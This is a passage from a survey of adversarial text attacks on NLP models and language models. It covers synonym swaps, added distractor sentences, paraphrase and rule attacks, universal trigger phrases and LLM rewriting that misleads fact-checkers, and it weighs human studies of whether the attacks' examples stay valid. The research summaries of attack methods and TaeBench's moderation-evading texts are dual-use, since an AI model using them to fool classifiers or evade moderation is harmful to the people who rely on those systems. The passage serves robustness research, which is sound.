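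| Victim | Success on short film reviews (50 queries) | Words changed by LBA | Success on Yelp reviews (200 queries) | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | about 72% | 19.8% | about 51% | 22.3% |

Word substitution still works on these models. All three resisted better than BERT on the longer Yelp reviews, but on the short reviews LLaMA 2 did about as badly as BERT and Vicuna did worse. GPT-4o was the hardest to fool and required the most changes, about four words in a 20-word film review and more than 30 in a typical Yelp review. With that many substitutions, it is doubtful whether the original label still holds. Volunteers recovered the correct label for only 70.4% of the short reviews that LBA altered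 to fool BERT, even though those had fewer changes. Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o therefore probably produced texts that a person would also read differently.

It is also unclear which model produced the GPT-4o figures. Guo and colleagues give its version as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", but GPT-4o-mini-tts is OpenAI's name for a text-to-speech model. LLaMA 2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and are small by present standards. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier isn't safe from synonym attacks just because it is a large language model, but its success rates can't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026.

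## Attack experiments that add or rewrite sentences

Swapping letters and synonyms mainly tests how a model handles single words. An attacker can also add a sentence without changing the original text, or rewrite the whole text while keeping its meaning. These attacks can expose other shortcuts, such as picking an answer because the words around it resemble the question.

### A sentence that resembles the question

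Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles, in which every answer is a string of words from the paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, appends one sentence to the paragraph. That sentence shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the attack takes four steps:

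1. It changes the question so that the real answer no longer fits. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with the words whose vectors are closest. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list that covers 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
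4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer.

AddSent succeeds when a model fails to respond to a change that matters, such as the difference between ABC and NBC. Jia and Liang call this fault overstability. Synonym attacks exploit the opposite fault, in which a model reacts to a change that doesn't matter. AddSent's extra sentence adds information to the paragraph but doesn't change the correct answer to the question, so the example is still valid.

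Jia and Liang scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "John Elway", for example, the answer "Elway" scores 67 out of 100. On 1,000 questions, AddSent reduced the average F1 of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust model scored 46.6. In the four models they examined more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers from the added sentence. A simpler version of the attack adds one approved sentence at random, without querying the model. It lowered the average F1 of those four models from 75.7 to about 43, compared with 31.3 for AddSent.

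People coped much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but much of that drop came from ordinary mistakes, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each question. When one randomly chosen sentence was added, human F1 fell only to 89.2.

The errors suggest that the models relied on word overlap. Of the questions one model still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The models also did better on short questions, since changing one word of a short question makes the added sentence much less similar to it. Another attack, AddAny, searches for the most harmful combination of ten words to append, which need not form a sentence. The four models' average F1 fell to 6.7 when AddAny could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it could use only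 common English words.

Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original questions plus altered copies. They did not use the crowd workers for this step because correcting a sentence for every training question would have cost too much.

| Test questions | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
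| AddSent with the sentence at the start and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

In the second row, retraining nearly eliminates the damage from the attack, but the third row shows that most of this gain depended on details of the attack. The retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Jia and Liang changed both the added sentence's position and the fake answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

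AddSent-Diverse, a later variant of AddSent, generates more varied sentences to keep models from learning such superficial clues, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019). Training on altered word vectors is another possible remedy, but *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that it made models only slightly more robust to AddSent. The best model there scored highest on the altered questions largely because it was also better at ordinary ones.

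### Paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, tested whether models depend on the order and structure of a sentence. They started with more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each an original and a version translated back from Czech, and used a parser to label the grammatical structure of every sentence. They then trained a network to turn the first sentence of a pair into the second, given the structure of the second.

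The network takes a sentence and a template, which is a rough outline such as "noun phrase, then verb phrase". A second network fills in the template's details before the first generates the paraphrase. The attack uses ten common templates and filters out paraphrases that differ too much from the original. It generates the paraphrases without using the victim model, and succeeds if at least one paraphrase fools that model.

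The attacked models were LSTMs. One correctly labelled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative but labelled "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" as positive. Iyyer and colleagues compared their network with back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back without controlling its structure. They tested both on film-review sentences (SST) and on an inference task (SICK), where the attack rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. Crowd workers judged samples of 100 harmful paraphrases.

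| Task and type of paraphrase | Harmful paraphrases that kept the original label | Texts with a harmful paraphrase, before retraining | The same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, chosen structure | 77.1% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Reviews, plain back-translation | 68.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Inference, chosen structure | 77.7% | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| Inference, plain back-translation | 81.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |

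Plain back-translation mostly replaces words, while the controlled network mostly rearranges them. The rearranged sentences caused errors on up to twice as many texts, so the models were sensitive to phrasing as well as vocabulary. The true rates are lower than those in the table because nearly a quarter of the harmful paraphrases from the controlled network no longer had the original label.

Retraining on controlled paraphrases removed about a quarter of the failures on reviews and two fifths of those on inference. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 83.1% to 83.0% on reviews and from 82.1% to 82.7% on inference. As Iyyer and colleagues point out, the training and test paraphrases came from the same templates, so this result doesn't establish robustness to other sentence structures.

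### Rules that produce many errors

A developer can't read thousands of failed paraphrases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, therefore condensed them into short replacement rules. Their method begins by translating a text into French and Portuguese and back. It scores each paraphrase $x'$ of a text $x$ by

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right),$$

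where $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the translation models turn $x$ into $x'$. That probability alone would be misleading, because a text with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. Dividing by $P(x \mid x)$, the probability of getting the original text back, makes scores for different texts comparable.

When a high-scoring paraphrase changes the model's answer, the method extracts the words that differ and turns them into candidate rules. For example, "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" give the rule "What color → Which color" and the broader "What + noun → Which + noun". The method discards rules that it estimates would preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. From the rest, it selects a small set that causes errors on as many texts as possible, and a person reviews the result.

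Single rewriting rules turned a small but noticeable share of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. With BiDAF, shortening "What is" to "What's" made 2% of them wrong, and ending a question with "??" instead of "?" made 3% wrong. For a sentiment classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% wrong, and replacing "is" with "was" made 4% wrong. For a model that answers questions about pictures, changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% wrong, probably because the training questions used American spelling. That model also failed on many questions beginning with "Which", because none of its training questions began with that word.

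Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or NLP to write their own rules. Up to ten of these rules together changed 3.0% of the correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of the correct sentiment labels. When the same people chose up to ten of the automatic rules, those rules changed 14.2% and 10.9%. Their review was necessary because, on average, they accepted only 8.7 of 20 automatic rules for the picture questions. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which can alter what a question asks.

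For retraining, the researchers applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and added the altered texts to it. The error rate on texts altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment analysis. Errors on unaltered texts rose from 44.4% to 45.7% in the first task and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% in the second, which is within the variation between training runs. Like the paraphrase experiment, this one tested the models on the same changes they had trained on. That is a fair test for a developer who wants to fix a known fault, such as the one with "What's", but it gives little evidence about how the models would handle rules that nobody has found yet.

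### One phrase for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single phrase that causes the same error when placed before almost any input. They call it a universal trigger. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model. The search looks for the phrase $t_{adv}$ that minimises the average loss for a wrong label $\tilde{y}$ over the texts $t$ in a collection $\mathcal{T}$:

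$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ L(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \big]$$

The search starts by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch. It then estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient, as HotFlip does, but averages the gradient over the batch. The estimate for replacing a word vector $e$ with $e'$ is $(e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e L$. The search picks the words with the lowest estimates, then repeats with another batch.

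Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would make a model misclassify film reviews when placed in front of them. They excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

For natural language inference, adding one word before the second sentence was enough to cause misclassification. The search for these trigger words used the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. A third model, DA-ELMo, was used only to test whether the triggers transferred. The table gives accuracy on SNLI with some of these triggers.

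| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neither | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradicts | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

With "nobody" in front, DA answered "contradicts" for 99.43% of the pairs whose correct label was "follows". That answer would be defensible if a reader took "nobody" as a negation, but "championship" lowered accuracy about as much without negating anything.

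These words work because of a quirk in the dataset. Some words in SNLI's second sentences occur much more often with one label than with the others. Wallace and colleagues measured this by pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)},$$

which is high when word $w$ and label $y$ occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest value of all for "contradicts". Other words with high values worked too, even though no gradient search had selected them. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced DA's accuracy on the "follows" pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. A model can therefore score well on SNLI partly by learning which words go with which label, without comparing the two sentences.

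Pairs with the label "contradicts" were harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict "follows" when the two sentences share many words. An attacker can't exploit that tendency with a fixed trigger, because the trigger can't match the words of every first sentence.

On SQuAD, one trigger phrase contained the false answer "new york", and BiDAF gave exactly that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Reducing the questions to the word "where" raised the success rate to 100%. The model was largely using a different shortcut, selecting a place name in a suitable setting whatever the question was about.

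The first triggers were easy to notice because most were nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fool classifiers and look more natural to readers. More recent models seem to resist the original method. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues ran it against four instruction-following models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, and scores rose by an average of 0.4 points. Fixed phrases can still work, however. A newer search found some that lowered the same models' scores by an average of 25.1 points when placed before the request and 40.2 points when placed after it. Some of that loss may come from phrases that act as competing instructions.

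### Rewriting by a language model

Large language models can rewrite a text in many ways without templates or translation. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 500 political claims so that fact-checking systems would mislabel them. These systems search for evidence and then label a claim true or false. The correct labels came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

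The attack could submit ten versions of each claim and received only the verdicts. After a failed attempt, GPT-4o used all the earlier attempts to revise its own instructions. Two similarity scores and two language-model judges checked that each version kept the meaning and read well. Bethany and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model simplified each text before the system gave its verdict.

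| Fact-checking system | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Success rate with simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

The success rates appear to cover only claims that a system had labelled correctly before the attack. If so, Perplexity's accuracy under attack was about 69%. ClaimBuster's 97.0% success rate mostly reflects failed searches, because this older system looks up claims by matching words and often replied that it lacked enough information, which counted as an error.

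TextFooler and three other attacks on letters and words succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three newer systems. This is weak evidence that rewriting is the stronger method, because those attacks need probabilities and so had to search against a substitute model. With ten queries, TextFooler also can't finish ranking the words of a typical claim.

It is also unclear how many rewrites were valid. Successful ones were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A false claim that something happened can become true if it is changed to "might have happened". Three annotators helped set the similarity thresholds using 200 other pairs, but nobody checked the successful rewrites. Simplification may have worked by making the phrasing easier, or by removing the hedges and so restoring the original claim, so its result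 doesn't show whether the rewrites were valid.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, studied rewording in question answering. Models were asked to answer questions from supplied passages, and the attacks could change only the question. A reworded question counted only if a language model judged that it and the original implied each other. Across ten models and three datasets, the attacks made answers less faithful to the passages, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. An unfaithful answer is not always false, however. Some attacks steered models towards replying "Unable to answer", which is a failure when the passages contain the answer but misleads a reader less than an invented fact would.

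## Studies that ask people whether the examples are valid

Researchers who asked people to judge adversarial examples have looked for three faults. All three occur in the ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on short film reviews that Morris and colleagues printed.

Sometimes an adversarial edit changes the correct label. TextFooler replaced "powerful" with "pompous" in a review that praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling". BERT classified the new version as negative, and many readers would agree. Other edits make the label unclear, as when "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable". Some edits only make the wording awkward, which isn't enough to make an example invalid. Changing "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", for instance, doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

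### Ratings of meaning and grammar

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler's attacks on BERT and the genetic attack on an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they had ten crowd workers judge each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree") to count as preserving meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

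The wording of the question affects the answers. Earlier evaluations had often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the one changed word reverses the meaning. Workers still disagreed when asked the clearer question, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer for an example. A low rating also doesn't show whether the label changed, because a worker may give one for a shift in meaning that doesn't change the reviewer's verdict.

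Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, which is rule-based. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, it found "a" before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

The workers also read a shuffled mix of real and altered short reviews and guessed which ones had been altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They spotted 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly marked about 19% of the real ones as altered.

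### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses the same search method as TextFooler but with tighter constraints. To set the limits, they asked people about pairs of words and then about pairs of passages at several levels of similarity. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the vectors of the swapped words and 0.98 between the vectors of the two texts. TFAdjusted also rejects any change in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

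The table shows both attacks against BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs, and nobody rated the meaning of the examples from either collection.

| Data | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
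| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The examples also became harder to spot: workers guessed correctly 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success. TFAdjusted succeeded on 52.9% of the short reviews when only that limit was removed, compared with 28.7% when only the limit on sentence similarity was removed and 11.6% when only the grammar check was removed.

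Morris and colleagues used the same tools to show that TextFooler had looked stronger than the genetic attack because its constraints were looser. When they gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often on the short reviews (95.0% against 91.1%). It was also slightly ahead under the strict constraints (12.0% against 10.6%).

Morris and colleagues also used both attacks to produce training data. From 9,595 short reviews, TextFooler made 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted made 825. They trained BERT on the original data plus one set or the other, using five random starting points for each. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. The difference may be due to wrong labels among TextFooler's examples, but that set was also about nine times as large, and the experiment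 didn't test the two factors separately.

Neither set made BERT significantly more robust when the researchers attacked it again. Alzantot and colleagues had found the same for the genetic attack, but Jin and colleagues had reported a gain from TextFooler's examples. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between their own training runs, and they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and had a lucky result.

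### Which label readers give

A more direct test of validity is to show people the altered text without the original and ask them to label it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy did this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals.

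Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.1% of the adversarial examples in a different class from the original. Readers also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the attacks changed people's classifications.

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of computer alteration |
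|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA (an improved genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Texts altered by the last four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from unaltered texts in how often readers found the correct label. All three attacks that take their substitutes from a masked language model (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) did worse, as one would expect, since such a model suggests likely words rather than synonyms. Readers found the correct label for 55.4% of BAE's texts, which is close to guessing when there are only two labels. BAE could have reversed the opinion in nearly half the reviews or left many of them without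 a clear opinion, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

The two columns measure different faults. Readers usually recovered the label of a TextFooler review but suspected a computer's involvement in 61.5% of cases. They were less suspicious of BAE's reviews but recovered the original label far less often. In training data, a fluent sentence with the wrong label may be more harmful than an odd one with the right label, because the error is harder to notice.

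Participants were more likely to suspect altered texts whose meaning was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of those they gave the lowest of four ratings for clarity, and 25.5% of those they gave the highest. They suspected only 44.6% of the altered texts in which they noticed grammatical errors, compared with 73.0% of those in which they noticed none, perhaps because they took mistakes as a sign of a human writer. An automatic checker was a poor substitute for readers here. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, whereas people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

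The attacks had changed up to 40% of the words in these texts. Participants saw heavily altered texts more often than lightly altered ones, which may not match the mix the attacks produce. The amount of change had no measurable effect on whether readers found the correct label, but heavily altered texts looked more suspicious, so the choice of texts affects the suspicion figures more than the label figures.

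### People as attackers

Algorithms often spoil the texts they alter, and people might do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to fool a sentiment classifier that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB reviews. The workers could only replace single words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw the classifier's new confidence, and the screen highlighted the words that most affected its answer.

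They succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice round that didn't require them to preserve meaning and grammar, the success rate had been 86%. A second group then rated how positive each altered review was on a five-point scale. Each text received between three and four ratings on average. Mozes and colleagues counted a mean rating below 3 as negative and above 3 as positive.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the original sentiment | Queries per valid success |
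|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE (replacement only) | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the algorithms did, although they were told to preserve the meaning. The highlighting may have contributed, since the words that most affect a sentiment classifier often carry the opinion. People's valid, successful examples read about as naturally as the algorithms' did.

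The average of 10.9 queries covers only successes that kept the sentiment, so it leaves out reviews on which people failed. It also omits the queries needed for the highlighting, which measures the effect of each word in the review, whereas TextFooler's 515 queries include its ranking of the words. If the highlighting were counted, people would still need fewer queries than TextFooler on most reviews, but the difference would be much smaller.

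Mozes and colleagues dropped 80 texts whose mean rating was exactly 3, which are the texts with the least clear sentiment. The percentages therefore mainly measure how often the label changed, not how often it became unclear. Word substitutions are also less likely to change the label of a long review. When TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, because the rest of it was clearly negative. In a one-sentence review, the same substitution would probably have reversed the label.

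### Degrees of suspicion

Morris et al. and Dyrmishi et al. asked people to judge, yes or no, whether a text had been tampered with. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) instead used a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). Crowd workers rated short film reviews altered by four attacks. Most texts got one rating, and 315 got three.

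Original reviews had an average rating of 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, so readers generally took both for human writing. Ratings for reviews altered by the genetic attack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24) did not differ significantly from those for the originals. Reviews altered by an attack that makes typing errors averaged 2.55, and those altered by BAE averaged 2.68. All three raters agreed on only 43 of the 315 texts.

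In these ratings, the percentage of texts that count as suspicious depends heavily on the cutoff. If only scores of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts. If everything above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, but also 61% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues' figure of 60% lies between the two. TextFooler raised more suspicion than BAE in Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiment but less in this one, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why.

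Suspicion had almost no correlation with the usual measures of similarity between the original and the altered text (−0.14 to 0.02). Requiring a high similarity score therefore does little to make an attack's output look human. Tonni and colleagues trained a separate model to predict suspicion and added it to TextFooler as a further constraint. In a small test on 23 reviews, chosen because TextFooler's versions were especially suspicious, judges preferred the new version in 18 cases.

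### Benchmarks built by discarding examples

Researchers can also use human judgement to remove invalid examples from a collection before testing models on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this in 2021 for AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of a widely used set of language tasks. They ran 14 attacks and had people check the results. About 90% of the generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators too. This figure includes both changed and unclear labels across several tasks and kinds of attack, so it does not contradict the much lower shares that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for sentiment.

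Validity matters especially for toxic text, because an attack has not beaten a moderation system if the altered text is no longer toxic. *TaeBench* (2024) is a benchmark of toxic texts altered to get past a detector. To build it, researchers ran more than 20 attacks and used a series of models to control the quality of the output. Training on the benchmark made toxicity detectors more resistant to attacks they had not seen. However, models did much of the filtering, so the benchmark's quality depends on how well their output matches readers' judgments.

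### Scores that discount invalid examples

Reporting validity separately leaves the headline success rate untouched. Work on automatic fact-checking offers a remedy. In 2019 Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues multiplied the average error rate that an attack causes by the share of its examples that people judge to be correct, and called the product potency. Suppose an attack causes errors on 60% of its examples and half of its examples are correct. Its potency is

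$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3.$$

The product only roughly corrects for invalid examples, because it assumes that errors are equally common among valid and invalid ones, which is often false. If an attack reverses the correct label, a model that gives the right answer for the new text is counted as wrong. If 50 of 100 examples are valid, and the model "errs" on 10 of those and on all 50 invalid ones, its error rate is 60% and the potency is again 0.3, although only 10 of the 100 examples exposed real mistakes.

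Removing invalid examples one at a time avoids this problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, define a revised success rate as

$$\text{ASR}_\epsilon = \frac{\big|\{x_{adv} \in S : C(x_{adv}, x) \ge \epsilon\}\big|}{\big|\{(x, y) : f(x) = y\}\big|},$$

where $S$ is the set of altered texts that fooled the model $f$, and $C$ is a score for how well the altered text keeps the meaning of the original. The denominator is the same as in the ordinary attack success rate. An example scoring below the threshold $\epsilon$ counts as a failed attack.

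In their first experiment, five of the researchers themselves rated meaning from 1 to 5. Once they removed the invalid examples, BAE's success rate fell from 99.6% to 11.7%. This drop of 87.9 percentage points is the source of the widely visible claim that attacks produce "up to 87.9% invalid adversarial examples", though as a share of BAE's successes it is 88.3%. The other attacks' success rates fell less: TextFooler's went from 98.8% to 17.8%, PWWS's from 87.6% to 29.0%, and A2T's from 80.1% to 45.2%.

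On these figures, only about 18% of TextFooler's successes are valid, while Mozes and colleagues put the share at 93%. Different questions account for much of the gap:

| Study | Judges | Question | Result for TextFooler | Fault measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 10 crowd workers per example | Did the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 out of 5 | Any change of meaning, with or without a new label |
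| Mozes and colleagues | 3 to 4 crowd workers per text | How positive is this review? | 93% of successes kept the sentiment | Changed label |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 participants in all | Is this review positive or negative? | 85.9% correct | Changed or unclear label, not separated |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 of the researchers | How close is the meaning? | About 18% of successes valid | Any change of meaning, with or without a new label |
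| Tonni and colleagues | 1 or 3 crowd workers per text | Did a computer alter this? | 2.24 out of 5, against 2.05 for originals | Bad or odd writing |

A change in meaning can leave the label unchanged. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, "sharp, smart satire" became "sharp, impertinent irony", which scored 2 out of 5, but the review still recommends the film.

### Language models as judges

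Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 13,000 altered texts from 1 to 5 and explain each score. They then trained TinyLlama, a much smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, to imitate these ratings. GPT-4 matched the human judges' scores exactly 72% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. TinyLlama's figures were 86% and 99%.

Ratings that agree within one point can still produce very different success rates. When the small model judged TextFooler's attacks on BERT with short film reviews, the success rate fell from 93.9% to 50.3% at a threshold of 2 and to 16.0% at a threshold of 3. A judge that is regularly off by a point could therefore make the same attack look three times as effective. GPT-4 also erred in different directions for different attacks. It put the valid success rate of a genetic attack at 35.3%, compared with the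 human judges' 28.8%, but put A2T's at 39.7%, compared with their 45.2%.

The judge's task was also easier than an ordinary reader's, because it saw the original next to the altered text with the changed words marked. Because the score measures meaning, harmless changes lower it, just as they lowered the human ratings. Tonni and colleagues found that GPT-4's suspicion scores helped a larger predictor but matched human opinion poorly on their own. GPT-4 was better at detecting that a text had been attacked than at estimating whether a person would notice. A language model can help screen a large collection, but someone still has to check a sample by hand and report the results for more than one threshold.

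### Whether the models are robust after all

Morris and colleagues infer from TFAdjusted's low success rate that models are "relatively robust" to existing synonym attacks when those attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. The inference holds only under that strict standard. TFAdjusted still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts that BERT had labelled correctly, and a spammer or troll can send just the versions that work.

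Strict thresholds also reject valid examples. One review in Morris and colleagues' sample called a film "a passable date film", and BERT labelled it negative. When TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", BERT switched to positive. That looks like a real mistake by BERT, since "presentable" is hardly higher praise, but TFAdjusted found no altered version of the review that met its limits.

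Zhou and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. On short film reviews, four attacks with their usual constraints succeeded 86.2% of the time on average, but only 25.6% after GPT-4 removed the invalid examples. Requiring a very high similarity score from a sentence encoder reduced the rate of valid successes to 3.5%. When the researchers instead used their small judge model during the search, so that the attack skipped bad substitutes and kept searching, the rate rose to 37.8%. The gain may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4 also supplied the judge model's training data. Even so, the ordinary attacks evidently returned invalid examples for many texts that also had valid ones.

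The models look even weaker if an example only has to keep its original label to count as valid. TextFooler fooled Mozes and colleagues' classifier on 99.4% of the long reviews, and readers judged that 93% of the altered reviews with a clear sentiment had kept the original one. The crowd workers, with only a few dozen attempts at each review, found valid examples for up to 28% of the reviews. Every model Wang and colleagues tested did far worse on AdvGLUE, from which people had removed the invalid examples, than on the ordinary tasks.

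## Experiments that train on altered text

The simplest form of adversarial training runs an attack on the training texts, gives each altered text the same label as its original, and trains the model on the original and altered texts together. The altered review from the TextFooler example, "A poignant story with grand acting", would be another positive review in the training set.

### Attacking once or throughout training

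In the simplest procedure, the researcher trains a model, attacks it once to get an altered version of each training text, and trains a second model on the originals and the altered texts. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call this offline augmentation. They compare it with online augmentation, in which the attack runs throughout training. At every step, half the texts are originals and half are adversarial examples made against the current version of the model.

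The timing of an attack matters because the attack finds the weak points of one particular model. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on IMDB reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.5%. They then retrained BERT on the same reviews, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. The new model correctly labelled 76.6% of the reviews altered in the first attack. A new TextFooler attack cut its accuracy to 1.6%, so it was just as vulnerable as the first model, but to different texts.

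Much of the text added by one-off augmentation therefore targets mistakes that the second model might not have made anyway. Repeated attacks keep producing examples that the current model gets wrong, which is also closer to the min-max objective, whose inner step searches for the worst text under the current parameters.

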